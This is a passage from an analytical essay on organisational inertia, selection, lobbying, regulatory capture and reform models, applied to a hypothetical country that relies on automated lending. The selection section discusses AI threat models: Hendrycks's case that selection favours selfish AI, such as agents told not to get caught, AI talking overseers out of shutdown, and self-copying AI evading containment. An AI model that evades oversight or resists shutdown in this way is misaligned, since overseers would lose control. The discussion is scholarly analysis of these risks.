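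The death rate for the whole population has also fallen, from 7.5% a period to 6.8%. It looks as if the firms have learned to survive, although every firm is exactly as likely to close as it was at the start. Singh and Lumsden raise the same possibility about real organisations: death rates that fall with age may reflect only the early disappearance of the weaker ones. (Studies of real firms have tested both the theory and this alternative.)

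Now suppose conditions turn against the inert firms, perhaps because customers want something those firms cannot supply. Inert firms start to close at 20% a period, while flexible ones still close at 10%. The inert firms remain a majority for four more periods, but after the fifth their share is about 49%, so five bad periods have more than reversed the gain in share from ten good ones. By then only about 20 of the original 100 firms are left, and a country that relied on them for loans would have a serious shortage.

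The example assumes that flexible firms cope well once conditions change, but whether they do depends on the kind of change. *Adaptation and inertia in dynamic environments* (2015) reports that frequent changes of direction undermine the value of exploration. If conditions reversed every two periods, a flexible firm might finish each reorganisation just as the next reversal made it useless, and the inert firms could do better by not reorganising.

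The assumption of a closed population matters even more. Suppose the closure rates stay at 5% and 10%, but a new flexible firm replaces every firm that closes. After ten periods, only about 30 of the 100 firms are inert, compared with 63% in the closed population, although inert firms survive just as well as before. New firms may become more inert as they age, as Hannan and Freeman expected, but the theorem for closed populations does not cover a market that firms keep entering.

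### Rigid firms in a country that can still change

A firm that struggles to change itself may still be easy for others to correct. A flexible bank may give Parliament more trouble than a rigid one. When the law on human review takes effect, a flexible bank can redesign its forms, retrain its officers and, within a month, be running a two-second review that looks compliant. A rigid bank might be unable to do this, so it would keep openly violating the law, and a supervisor could easily find it and close it.

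A population of rigid firms can also change quickly through turnover. According to Singh and Lumsden, the main tenet of organisational ecology, the field that grew out of Hannan and Freeman's work, is that populations of organisations change largely through foundings and deaths. Suppose that none of the forty banks can alter its lending, but that 15% of banks close each year and banks with proper human review replace them. After five years about 22 of the forty would be newcomers, so more than half the sector would be lending differently.

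Newcomers may not come. According to research that Singh and Lumsden review, failures free up resources for founders, but a very large number of failures discourages them. New organisations also fail more often than old ones, partly because established competitors already have the customers. And if newcomers copy whatever the surviving banks do, turnover does not change how banks lend.

Parliament can also influence which firms die. For the same hundred firms, again half inert and half flexible at the start, the table gives the inert share after ten periods under different conditions.

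| Inert firms that close each period | Flexible firms that close each period | New firms | Inert share after ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | 63% |
| 5% | 15% | None | 75% |
| 15% | 10% | None | 36% |
| 5% | 10% | A flexible firm replaces each one that closes | 30% |

The second row models the parliament that demands more review but checks only the paperwork. Only the flexible firms obey, and if this adds five percentage points to their risk of closing, the inert share rises to 75%. In the third row, parliament leaves the flexible firms alone and closes an extra 10% of the inert ones each period, and the inert share falls to 36%. Both policies put pressure on firms, but only under the second are firms that refuse to change more likely to close than firms that change.

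Selection therefore only partly resembles an agent that protects itself. The agent in the shutdown model gives something up in advance because it expects that someone may press the button. Selection cannot respond to an expectation. Through selection alone, a fine that parliament has announced for next year has no effect on the mix of banks until it starts to put some of them out of business. Managers may respond to the announcement, but then the resistance comes from people who want something. Selection can leave a population full of members that are hard to change, but only by removing the others first.

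### Whether AI would make organisations more rigid

Hannan and his co-authors wrote about organisations made of people, so extending their theorems to firms that run on AI requires inference, which can support predictions of either more or less resistance to correction.

AI could well increase opacity. If a bank's lending system feeds its fraud checks, staffing plans and reports to the regulator, and other AI systems built most of the connections, the managers may not know what a change will break. According to the theorem about opacity, selection would then favour the banks that change nothing.

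On the other hand, AI could weaken the link between reliability and rigidity that the 1984 argument depends on. People reproduce a procedure through habit and training, which take years to build or replace. A program can repeat a procedure many times without variation, and its owner can replace the program overnight. A firm that ran mostly on software might be both more reliable than a human one and easier to change. It would still be bound by contracts, and its customers and suppliers would expect it to work in the old way. Hannan and Freeman also counted these ties among the sources of inertia.

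A toy calculation (not the sociologists' own model) shows how the two effects might combine. Suppose that changing one department forces changes in *m* others on average, each of which forces changes in *m* more. If *m* is less than 1, the whole cascade involves 1/(1 − *m*) departments on average. If *m* is 0.5 and the departments change one after another, taking four weeks each, the average reorganisation involves two departments and takes eight weeks. If AI cuts the work to one week per department but connects the departments so closely that *m* rises to 0.9, the average reorganisation involves ten departments and takes ten weeks, which is longer than before even though each department changes four times faster. If *m* rose only to 0.6, it would take two and a half weeks.

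The answer depends on whether firms use AI mainly to speed up changes or to connect systems that used to be separate. Researchers could measure both by timing reorganisations and counting how many other systems each one disturbed.

### Selection among AI systems

Selection acts on AI systems as well as firms. Companies keep some systems, drop others, and copy the ones that do well. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that this process is natural selection in the full sense and will probably produce AI systems that act against human interests.

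Hendrycks starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin laid down for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and variants must spread at different rates. AI systems plausibly meet all three. Developers produce many systems for different purposes, build new ones from the data, designs and code of old ones, and copy the successful ones more. Hendrycks points out that the Price equation requires only some similarity from one generation to the next, so the systems don't need to reproduce themselves. Evolution depends on the number of generations rather than the time elapsed, and developers can produce generations quickly, so it need not take centuries.

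He next argues that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others. He distinguishes this from selfish intent. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs knows nothing about genes, but such lions leave more offspring. Similarly, an AI system that takes over a task and puts someone out of work may count as selfish without intending anything.

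Hendrycks illustrates the danger with instructions that companies might give their AI agents. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less scrupulous company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first one has and more, so it will generally do better, and other companies will copy it. On this argument, building safe systems doesn't solve the problem, because less careful developers will build others that displace them. Hendrycks says that global coordination could prevent this competition, but that it would have to be unprecedented.

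Much of the story that follows is about AI systems that resist correction themselves, by manipulating their overseers and talking them out of using the off switch. This cannot happen in a society whose systems are all corrigible. But Hendrycks's point about intent still applies, because if the systems that remain are the ones people find hardest to give up, the result may look like self-preservation even though every system would have accepted shutdown.

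### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, don't find the argument compelling as it stands. They accept that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but dogs and maize meet them too. Using a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they argue that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian as intelligent planners direct more of it. AI developers choose which systems to continue and can select for docility and obedience, as people did when they domesticated animals. Under these conditions, even fierce competition need not favour selfish systems.

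The Price equation can't settle the dispute, because it holds for both a dog breeder's kennel and a wild population. Its covariance term is the same whether a predator or a breeder removes the same animals. The two sides disagree about what determines fitness, which for AI systems depends on who chooses among them and what those choosers want.

Boudry also thinks that selection is a better reason to worry than instrumental convergence. In an essay for Human Progress, he notes that no chess engine resists being switched off just before it delivers mate, even though this stops it from winning. He argues that a strong drive to survive comes from many generations of blind selection. He does worry about AI systems that "go feral" by copying themselves without human supervision.

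In 2026, the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels reopened the question in *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without human direction. They fear that AI development is moving towards the second. Their main recommendation, according to a statement on the paper from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is to keep the reproduction of AI systems under complete and centralised human control.

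Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes and answers their objections. The main objection is that people breed animals for traits like fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect how controllable the animal is, whereas developers select AI for the intelligence that might let it escape control. Boudry replies that people have selected chess computers for strength for decades without making them harder to control. But a chess program only plays chess, so the example is weak evidence about systems that write code and send emails.

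Müller and colleagues also object that nobody controls the breeding alone. A company may select its system for docility, but platforms then favour the versions that hold people's attention, and markets reward whoever releases first. Boudry considers this still to be breeding, but with many breeders, as with medieval crops and dogs. Bad breeders can do harm, as tobacco companies did when they made cigarettes more addictive, but the harm comes from human aims such as profit.

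This reply answers Hendrycks better than it answers the worry about the lending country. If Boudry is right, no AI system there will fight for its survival, but breeders select for obedience to themselves, and the breeder here is the bank, not parliament. Boudry also says many historical breeders' decisions were unconscious. Farmers could change a crop unintentionally by sowing whatever seed they had left, and managers could similarly make a bank dependent on software by renewing whatever caused the least trouble that year. The bank can end up with software that is hard to give up without anyone intending it, whereas tobacco companies aimed for that in their cigarettes.

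In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong. Developers have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests may not reveal rare failures. If a system fails disastrously once in a million decisions, a test of ten thousand decisions has only about a 1% chance of catching a failure. They add that more useful systems are harder to control, and that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, though they grant that this behaviour did not evolve.

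Müller and colleagues argue that incomplete containment of a freely evolving AI population would select for systems that get around it, just as an antibiotic that kills most bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry accepts this for feral systems but expects an arms race, like the long one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a catastrophe. Such selection comes closer to an agent's resistance than anything in the theory of inertia, because the attempt at control itself produces the resistance. Something similar might happen with corrigible systems if inspectors removed every lending system whose review records looked bad. Banks would be left with the systems whose records looked good, including some that were better at producing good records but no better at lending.

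The arithmetic of the hundred firms also applies to corrigible AI systems. Suppose a large company runs 100 of them. Fifty work alone, and fifty supply data to the payroll, the customer accounts and one another. Each quarter, managers switch off 10% of the standalone systems but only 5% of the connected ones, because removing a connected system interrupts other work. After ten quarters, about 63% of the remaining systems are connected. The company has become harder to change because a larger share of its systems are difficult to remove, even though every system that managers switched off complied at once.

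Such lock-in need not last. Hendrycks himself describes how Microsoft required Internet Explorer for certain websites and prevented users from removing it, yet people still left it for better browsers. But they could install another browser alongside it and switch gradually, which is harder to do with a payroll system.

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a comment on *Evolvable AI*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the system around the model as well as the model itself. For the company with 100 systems, the assessment could start by recording each system a manager considered switching off, what else would have had to stop, and whether the manager left it running.

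## Economic models of vested interests, capture and blocked reform

Unlike selection, a bank's managers can respond to a fine that parliament has announced but not yet imposed, perhaps by hiring a lobbyist. Economists and political scientists have modelled how such people block reforms, and how reforms fail when nobody sets out to block them. Five of these models are relevant to the lending country. None of them includes AI, so any conclusions we draw from them about AI are inferences.

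### Ten firms against a hundred million people

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. A successful campaign benefits everyone in the group, including members who contributed nothing, so each would rather let the others contribute, which economists call free riding.

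Suppose a rule earns ten firms $10 million each and costs 100 million people $2 each. Repealing it would cost the firms $100 million and save the public $200 million. Suppose also that each dollar spent on campaigning raises or lowers the chance of repeal by one in five million. A dollar spent by one of the firms is then worth $2 to that firm, whatever the other nine do, while a dollar spent by a citizen is worth less than a ten-thousandth of a cent to that citizen. So the firms campaign, the citizens don't, and the rule survives.

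The number of firms that share the gain matters as much as its size. If a hundred firms gained $1 million each, a dollar of campaigning would be worth $20 to the industry but only 20 cents to the firm that spent it, so no firm would pay on its own. The firms would need a trade association, which might raise the money by selling services to its members.

The firms in this model know what they are blocking and intend to block it, but only for the money. They may have no opinion about whether the rule is good.

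Now suppose AI makes each campaign dollar ten times as effective by drafting briefs and finding undecided legislators. Campaigning alone used to be worthwhile only for someone with more than $5 million at stake. Now $500,000 is enough, so each of the hundred smaller firms starts to campaign. A citizen with $2 at stake still has no reason to, and would not until a dollar became 2.5 million times as effective as it was originally. On these numbers, cheaper lobbying brings in medium-sized interests long before the public. Some of these interests may favour reform. A builder who loses customers because banks refuse mortgages for reasons nobody can explain could easily have $500,000 at stake.

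### Regulation as something an industry acquires

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to favour the interests of the industry it regulates over those of the public. The best-known theory of it comes from *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, explains that he drew on Olson for the idea that compact groups of producers organise better than consumers do. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers now associate the article with the idea.

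Stigler began with the state's power to take people's money and forbid them to trade, which no private firm lawfully has. Industries would like to use that power, and in exchange they can offer political parties the votes and money they need. He argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey.

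Voters put up little resistance, in his account, because they must decide about everything at once through a few representatives, and learning about each policy takes more effort than it is worth to them. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies. The voters who would have paid for those favours hardly notice, and no politician can stay in office on the support of people who are only mildly opposed to oil import quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards.

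An industry can ask the state for money, control over who may enter the market, measures against substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), or help in fixing prices. Stigler expected that an industry would usually rather control entry than receive money, because newcomers would take a share of any subsidy. Import quotas for American oil refiners cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although by his account $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry.

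Selection leaves open a way of correcting the lending country. Even if none of the forty banks can change how it lends, new banks with proper human review might replace them. Control over entry could prevent this. Stigler's general hypothesis is that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. Suppose the forty banks persuade parliament, in the name of safety, to license only lenders with ten years of lending records. No newcomer has such records, so the sector stays as it is.

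Rules that do good can have a similar side effect. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman cites the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make American banks safer but imposed high fixed costs that led many smaller banks to leave the market. The largest banks in the lending country might therefore come to support the law on human review if it required a review department that only they could afford. AI could weaken this effect by making compliance cheaper for small banks.

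Peltzman also makes a less absolute claim than Stigler about how much industries gain from regulation. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that powerful firms can turn government action against the common good, but denies that regulation is therefore always worse than the problem it addresses. A ProMarket essay says that Stigler "overclaims".

Peltzman's 1976 model gives a reason to expect incomplete capture. A politician who sets a price wants support from customers as well as from the industry. Suppose banks earn 20*m* − *m*² million dollars when their markup on each loan is *m* dollars above cost. Their profit peaks at $100 million, when *m* is 10. Cutting the markup from $10 to $9 costs them only $1 million and saves borrowers a dollar on every loan, so a politician who loses even a modest number of votes over high markups will set the markup below the one the banks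 would choose. If each dollar of markup loses as much support as $8 million of profit wins, the politician's best markup is $6. If borrowers become angrier and the figure rises to $12 million, the best markup falls to $4. Policy therefore moves toward what borrowers want as they apply more pressure, as it should in a correctable country.

Stigler, by contrast, thought it pointless to appeal to the regulators. Economists had long criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railroads, for favouring the railroads. Stigler compared this to criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. To get a different commission, reformers would have to change its political support and end the rewards commissioners received for serving the industry. Capture of this kind would persist even if the regulator's entire staff were replaced, which makes it a good candidate for what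 Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, even though some of the people involved want the outcome.

Stigler also wrote that the political process would filter out fewer of people's weaker preferences if citizens could learn about policies and express their wishes more easily. AI might make both easier. An assistant that already reads its owner's mail could check every bill before parliament and write to the right legislator, so free riding would no longer save the owner any effort. That would reduce the burden of taking part, which seems to be the harder obstacle, judging by the campaign arithmetic. But a legislator who receives a hundred million automatic letters may stop reading letters. And a regulator that cannot understand a bank's lending system without the bank's own AI has a new reason to see things as the bank does.

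### A majority that votes against a reform most people would gain from

Reforms can also fail without a lobby against them. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that voters may reject a reform that would benefit most of them, because some do not know whether they will gain.

Take a hundred voters and a reform that gives 51 of them $5 each and costs the other 49 $1 each. If all of them knew how they would fare, the reform would pass by 51 votes to 49. But suppose that only 49 of the winners know they will win. The remaining 51 voters know that two of them will gain $5 and 49 will lose $1, but not which two. Each of them can expect

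(2 × 5 − 49 × 1)/51 ≈ −0.76 dollars.

All 51 vote against, and the country forgoes a total gain of $206.

In Fernandez and Rodrik's example, 60% of the population would each gain 0.2 from a reform and 40% would each lose 0.2. Two-fifths of the population know they will gain. The other three-fifths do not know how they will fare. A third of them will gain and two-thirds will lose, so each expects to lose about 0.067 and votes no.

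The voters in this model are rational, forward-looking and risk-neutral, and they know exactly how many people will gain from the reform. They don't value the status quo for its own sake, and each would give it up for a higher expected income.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that most of them turn out to dislike. Fernandez and Rodrik argue that this mistake can be corrected, because once the reform is in force, people find out how they have fared and can vote to repeal it. If voters instead reject a reform that most of them would have liked, they don't learn how it would have affected them, so they will reject it again however often they vote.

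In the example with a hundred voters, the 49 people who are sure to win gain $245 between them, so they could try to buy the votes of the other 51 by promising them a dollar each. But after the vote, the 51 actual winners would be a majority and could vote to stop the payments. Fernandez and Rodrik point out that a country with costless lobbying would not have this problem, because people who stood to gain a lot could have more influence than a single vote gives them. Lobbying would therefore help a useful reform pass here, although it protects a harmful rule in Olson's example.

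In a 2004 comment, also titled *Resistance to Reform*, the economist Antonio Ciccone found a gap in Fernandez and Rodrik's argument. They illustrate it with a model of trade reform in which workers can pay to move to the industry that gains. Some workers who would have opposed the reform had they known the cost of moving may support it while they are unsure. By the time they learn the cost, they have already paid part of it, and the industry they could move to has become more attractive. They move, and then vote to keep the reform. Uncertainty therefore creates no general bias against reform in that model. Ciccone shows that the bias appears in a modified version, where moving is free but workers do not know how productive they will be in the new industry.

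He also notes that uncertainty blocks some harmful reforms. If a reform gave 51 voters $1 each and cost 49 voters $5 each, the winners would pass it if they knew who they were, even though the hundred voters together would lose $194. If nobody knew who would win, each voter would expect to lose $1.94 and all hundred would reject it.

Automating the banks was a reform, so Ciccone's point may explain some of the support for keeping it. A clerk who has already paid to retrain in maintaining lending software may vote to keep the software, even though she would have opposed it had she known beforehand what retraining would cost her.

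If AI makes it less clear who would lose from a reform, the reform could become harder or easier to pass. With the same 51 winners and 49 losers, if only 40 of the winners know they will win, the 60 people who are unsure include 11 winners and all 49 losers. Each of them expects to gain (11 × 5 − 49)/60, or 10 cents, so the reform passes unanimously. In this example, uncertainty defeats the reform only when the unsure group contains between one and nine winners. AI might also reduce uncertainty by forecasting how a law would affect each household. A trial of human lending in a few towns would be another way to find out who gains and who loses.

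### When every player must agree

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis studied how the number of veto players affects what a country can change. A veto player is a person or body whose consent a change requires. Each veto player has a set of changes it prefers to the status quo, and only changes in every player's set can pass. Adding a player can shrink this overlap or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it.

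Suppose officers in the lending country really decide 20% of loans. The lower house wants them to decide 80%, the upper house 50% and the president 25%, and each accepts only changes that move the figure closer to the one it wants. The lower house would accept any increase, the upper house anything between 20% and 80%, and the president anything between 20% and 30%. The three can agree on any figure between 20% and 30%.

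Now a constitutional amendment gives a veto to the central bank, whose ideal is 10%. The bank accepts only figures between 0 and 20%, so no change can pass. Together the four players keep the country at 20%, although none of them would choose that figure if it could decide alone. If the bank's ideal had been 60%, its veto would have made no difference.

If the share of loans that officers decide fell to zero, every player, even the central bank, would accept raising it to any level below 20%. Deadlock in this model therefore eases when conditions get bad enough that every player dislikes them. An agent that protects its goal would instead fight hardest when its position is most at risk.

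For AI, the greater danger may be change that needs no vote. With these four players, no new law can pass while officers decide anywhere between 10% and 80% of loans. Suppose officers decided 70% when parliament last legislated, but now decide only 20% because they have come to rely on better software. No veto player had to approve the software update. The upper house and the president, who once thought officers decided too many loans, now think they decide too few, but the central bank can still block any increase. The lending system itself would not be a veto player if it were corrigible, but AI might create others that no constitution mentions, such as a vendor whose engineers are the only people able to alter the system.

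The same vetoes also block bad reforms, and the model leaves out bargaining. If parliament paired the lending law with something the central bank badly wanted, the package might pass. Dani Rodrik's 1996 survey, *Understanding Economic Policy Reform*, suggests that combining reforms in this way helped Latin American governments open their economies to trade. Rodrik measures a reform's political difficulty by how many pesos of income it moves between groups for each peso of overall gain. With plausible figures, removing an import tariff moves five. If the government combines the tariff cut with measures that end very high inflation, and these raise everyone's income by 10%, the figure falls well below one.

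By the same logic, a serious failure of automated lending might let parliament attach a reform to a rescue that every bank needs. But Rodrik warns that it is almost impossible to refute the idea that crises cause reform, because when a country in crisis fails to reform, people can always say the crisis was not yet severe enough.

He also describes a model by Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen in which two groups both suffer while a reform is delayed. Whichever group gives in must bear more of the cost, and neither knows how badly the delay is hurting the other. Each waits for the other to give in, so both may lose heavily before one of them does. Banks and their software vendors could behave like this if both wanted to repair a lending system but disagreed about who should pay.

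### When the powerful spend more to cancel a reform

*Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models what happens when a reform changes who has formal power, which comes from law or a constitution, but leaves everyone free to seek actual power, which comes from money, organisation or force. In its background paper for the 2024 economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) counts the article among those that help explain how institutions persist and change.

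In their model, an elite and a much larger group of citizens compete for control in each period. The winner chooses the economic institutions for that period, which either let workers earn competitive wages or hold wages down for the elite's benefit. The winner also decides whether the country will be a democracy in the next period.

The elite's power depends on what its members spend on things like bribery, paramilitaries and capturing political parties. The citizens' power has an unpredictable part, which reflects how well they happen to organise, plus a fixed bonus η in a democracy. Citizens could also spend money, but none does because each has so little to gain, which is Olson's free-rider problem again.

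Each member of the elite goes on spending until the last dollar buys exactly one dollar of expected gain. In a democracy, this means

φ × *f*(φ*M*θ − η) × (Δ*R* + βΔ*V*) = 1.

Here *M* is the number of elite members, θ is what each one spends, and φ is how much power a dollar buys. The function *f* measures how likely the citizens' unpredictable power is to fall near the level that would make the two sides equal. The higher *f* is, the more a little extra spending would improve the elite's chances. Δ*R* is what a member gains this period if the elite takes control, Δ*V* is how much better off a member is starting a period outside a democracy than in one, and β is the weight members give to the next period.

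Outside a democracy, the same equation holds without η. If money buys as much power in both systems, the rest of the equation is the same, so each member of the elite must spend η/(φ*M*) more in a democracy to cancel the citizens' bonus. The elite then wins just as often as it would without democracy, and the economic institutions are just as likely to favour it.

The table shows this for a hypothetical case with ten elite members. Each gains $40 million from a period of control, gives the next period a weight of 0.9, and gets one unit of power for every million dollars spent. The citizens' unpredictable power follows an exponential distribution that starts at −10 and has a mean of zero. The last column holds spending at its first-row level.

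| Citizens' bonus in a democracy | Spending per elite member | Elite's chance of control | Its chance had spending not risen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.39 million | 75.0% | 75% |
| 3 | $0.69 million | 75.2% | 66% |
| 6 | $1.00 million | 75.3% | 54% |
| 9 | $1.31 million | 75.5% | 39% |

A bonus of 9 would have cut the elite's chance of control almost in half if the elite had not responded, but with its response the chance rises by half a percentage point. Acemoglu and Robinson prove that the chance rises whenever their conditions hold, because the elite would lose more under democracy with a bigger bonus, which gives its members more reason to avoid it. The increase here is small, so the important result is that the reform fails to reduce the elite's chance of control.

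The exact cancellation depends on convenient assumptions, and it fails if each further unit of influence costs more than the last. If money buys less power in a democracy, the elite makes up only part of what it has lost, and a bigger bonus for the citizens could help or hurt them. If the bonus is so large that the first dollars of elite spending have no chance of changing the result, the elite may spend nothing, and democracy then lasts. Acemoglu and Robinson add that the equilibrium with high spending may still exist in this case, so the outcome can depend on what people expect.

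They also consider a country where overthrowing democracy is harder than influencing economic policy. Under some further assumptions, the elite spends so much in a democracy, partly to try to end it, that economic institutions favour the elite more often than they would without democracy. Citizens still choose democracy if it gives them enough other benefits, such as public services. Acemoglu and Robinson call this captured democracy.

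If AI made influence cheaper to buy, φ would rise. They prove that a higher φ gives the elite more control. In the example with a bonus of 9, doubling φ raises the elite's chance of control from 75.5% to about 88%, while spending per member falls from $1.31 million to about $1 million. A researcher who measured the elite's influence by lobbying budgets would wrongly conclude that it was shrinking.

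AI might also help citizens organise, but in this model that is not enough by itself. With a bonus of 3, if AI gave the citizens five more units of power in every period, whether or not the country was a democracy, each elite member would spend another $500,000 and the elite's chance of control would stay at 75.2%. Reducing what the elite stands to win works better. With a bonus of 9, if each member gained $30 million from control instead of $40 million, the elite's chance would fall to about 67.5%. For the lending country, that would mean making click-through lending less profitable instead of giving parliament another formal power over the banks.

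### Who has to want the resistance

The models by Olson, Stigler, and Acemoglu and Robinson all include people who knowingly block a reform for their own ends, so in those cases "no one wants it" could be true only of the AI systems. In Tsebelis's model, a rule requiring everyone's consent can block reform even if nobody prefers the status quo. Fernandez and Rodrik's voters are harder to classify, because they choose to reject the reform, but only because each expects to lose from it, and most of the country would have been glad of the result. In these last two models, the outcome depends heavily on how the country makes decisions, as it did in the voting cycle.

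None of the five is a case of pure selection, where nobody has any preference about the reform. None needs a group with a mind of its own either, though Acemoglu and Robinson's elite nearly looks like one. Each member of that elite spends separately and for private gain, yet their total spending adjusts to almost any change in the citizens' formal power. Someone who saw only the totals could predict them quite well by treating the elite as a single agent that wanted to win three-quarters of the time. By Dennett's test, that would count in favour of calling the elite an agent, but the members' separate decisions already explain the totals.

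Their model is also the closest match to the AI agent that defends its off switch. An elite member weighs spending on influence against a better chance of control, much as that agent weighs what it loses by using a trick against a lower chance of shutdown. Both act before the threatened change happens, and both do more when the threat grows. A more patient elite also spends more, because some of that spending buys control in later periods.

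The likeness is nearly exact for each member of the elite, because each is a person with a goal, but it is only partial for the country as a whole. The elite protects its income, and would accept any lending rules parliament chose if it could earn as much under them. Corrigible AI systems would not weaken this kind of resistance and could easily strengthen it, because a lending system that accepts every instruction from its bank will also write the bank's letters to parliament opposing reform.

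## Studies of real firms, regulators and reforms

Researchers can check parts of these models against the records of real organisations. If rigid firms outlast flexible ones, firms that reorganise should close more often than firms that don't. If industries buy influence, someone must be selling it, and its price should depend on who holds office.

### Whether firms that change die sooner

Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, tested the theory of structural inertia on American airlines. In October 1978 a new law ended four decades of federal control over who could enter the industry and what airlines could charge. The study covered 1962 to 1985 and included the 136 of 178 certified airlines that had good enough records. It counted four kinds of strategic change: starting to carry more than one kind of load (passengers, mail, parcels or freight), cutting back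 to one kind, buying into other businesses, and selling off subsidiaries.

The data include 89 such changes and 62 failures, and none of the four kinds of change made failure significantly more likely. This is a problem for the theorem that selection increases inertia, because the theorem requires flexible firms to fail at a higher rate.

The evidence is thin, however. The airlines in the study sold off subsidiaries only ten times. The estimated effect was an increase in failures, but the standard error was more than three-quarters as large as the estimate, so the study could have missed a sizeable effect. Kelly and Amburgey also cite earlier studies with mixed results. Two of four kinds of basic change were associated with a higher risk of failure among voluntary organisations, as were three of eight among Californian savings and loan associations, so the danger seems to depend on what an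 organisation changes.

Kelly and Amburgey had expected airlines to change strategy more often after deregulation in 1978. Instead, airlines bought and sold other businesses less often, and Kelly and Amburgey count this against Hannan and Freeman's theory. But under that theory, an organisation is inert when it reorganises much more slowly than its surroundings change, and airlines that kept their strategy after deregulation arguably fit that description. Or the airlines may have been changing in ways the study did not record, since Kelly and Amburgey acknowledge that they left out new route networks, fare structures and frequent-flyer programmes.

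Airlines that had made one kind of change tended to repeat it, but were generally no more likely to make other kinds. By analogy, a bank that updates its lending software every week might be no better at putting people back in charge of loans. The pattern may not be general, since *Dynamics of Organizational Inertia, Routines, and Adaptation* cites later work by Beck, Brüderl and Woywode in which further change became less likely as changes accumulated.

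Older airlines also made two of the four changes less often, as the theory predicts, although studies of voluntary organisations and day-care centres in Toronto had found the opposite. Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos (2014), in *Age-Related Structural Inertia*, compared firms with their own younger selves, using the patents of 61 biotechnology firms from 1987 to 1994. They described each patent by which of 2,458 technical subclasses its citations fell into, and measured how far each firm's whole collection of patents shifted each year. A firm's collection shifted more slowly as the firm aged, at least up to about age twenty, beyond which they had hardly any data. Selection among firms cannot explain this result, because removing some firms does not slow down the others.

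Part of the slowdown may come from the measure, which averages over all the patents a firm holds. If a firm with one patent adds a second that differs from it in eight subclasses, its collection moves by 4. If a firm with nine patents adds a tenth that is just as different from its nearest neighbour, the collection moves by only 0.8. Le Mens and colleagues adjust for the number of patents and report that other measures of speed give the same result, but they present the analysis mainly as a proof of concept.

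They attribute this to people growing attached to what they know. The longer people have worked with an arrangement, the more likely they are to oppose changing it, and people in older organisations have, on average, worked with their arrangements for longer. Here the resistance comes from many people who each want to keep something familiar, though the patent data do not test whether this is what slowed the firms. In their model, rapid staff turnover weakens the effect. Replacing most of the staff with software might weaken it further, unless the remaining managers grew attached to the software.

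### What lobbyists' clients pay for

American lobbying firms must report what each client pays and which lobbyists do the work. Many lobbyists used to work for members of Congress. Lobbyists often say that clients hire them for their ability and knowledge. If clients paid only for these, a lobbyist's revenue should not depend on whether their former employer is still in office.

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) tracked this revenue from 1998 to 2008. It compared lobbyists whose former employer left Congress with those whose former employer, from the same party and chamber, stayed. Senators' departures affected 88 lobbyists, whose revenue fell by 24% on average. For a typical lobbyist that meant about $182,000 a year, although this figure includes the full value of contracts shared with colleagues. Revenue had not been falling before the senator left,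 but it dropped within six months and was still about 20% lower three years later.

Revenue fell by 36% if the departing senator sat on the Finance Committee and by 31% if the senator sat on Appropriations. There was no significant fall if the senator sat on neither of these powerful committees.

So clients pay for access to people in power, as the models of Olson, Stigler, and Acemoglu and Robinson would lead us to expect. But Blanes i Vidal and colleagues say they have no direct evidence of what clients get for their money, so their study doesn't show whether the access changes any laws. They also tracked lobbyists rather than clients, and a client who lost access to one senator may have hired another senator's former aide. If so, the industry would keep its influence after a senator left office, even though the lobbyist who once worked for that senator would lose theirs.

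### How much proof capture needs

A regulator that repeatedly decides in an industry's favour may have yielded to pressure or concluded that the industry was right. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people who allege capture seldom check which. They count a pattern of favourable decisions as capture only if the industry intended it and acted to bring it about.

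They therefore ask anyone who alleges capture to give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong. The accuser must also provide evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry deliberately worked for the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Some well-known evidence fails this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. He expected the commission to adopt the railroads' point of view as it grew older. His letter is a prediction, not a record of what the commission did, though writers have often quoted it as proof of capture. Stigler recommended inferring a regulation's true purpose from who gains by it. The economist Roger Noll replied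 that every policy redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

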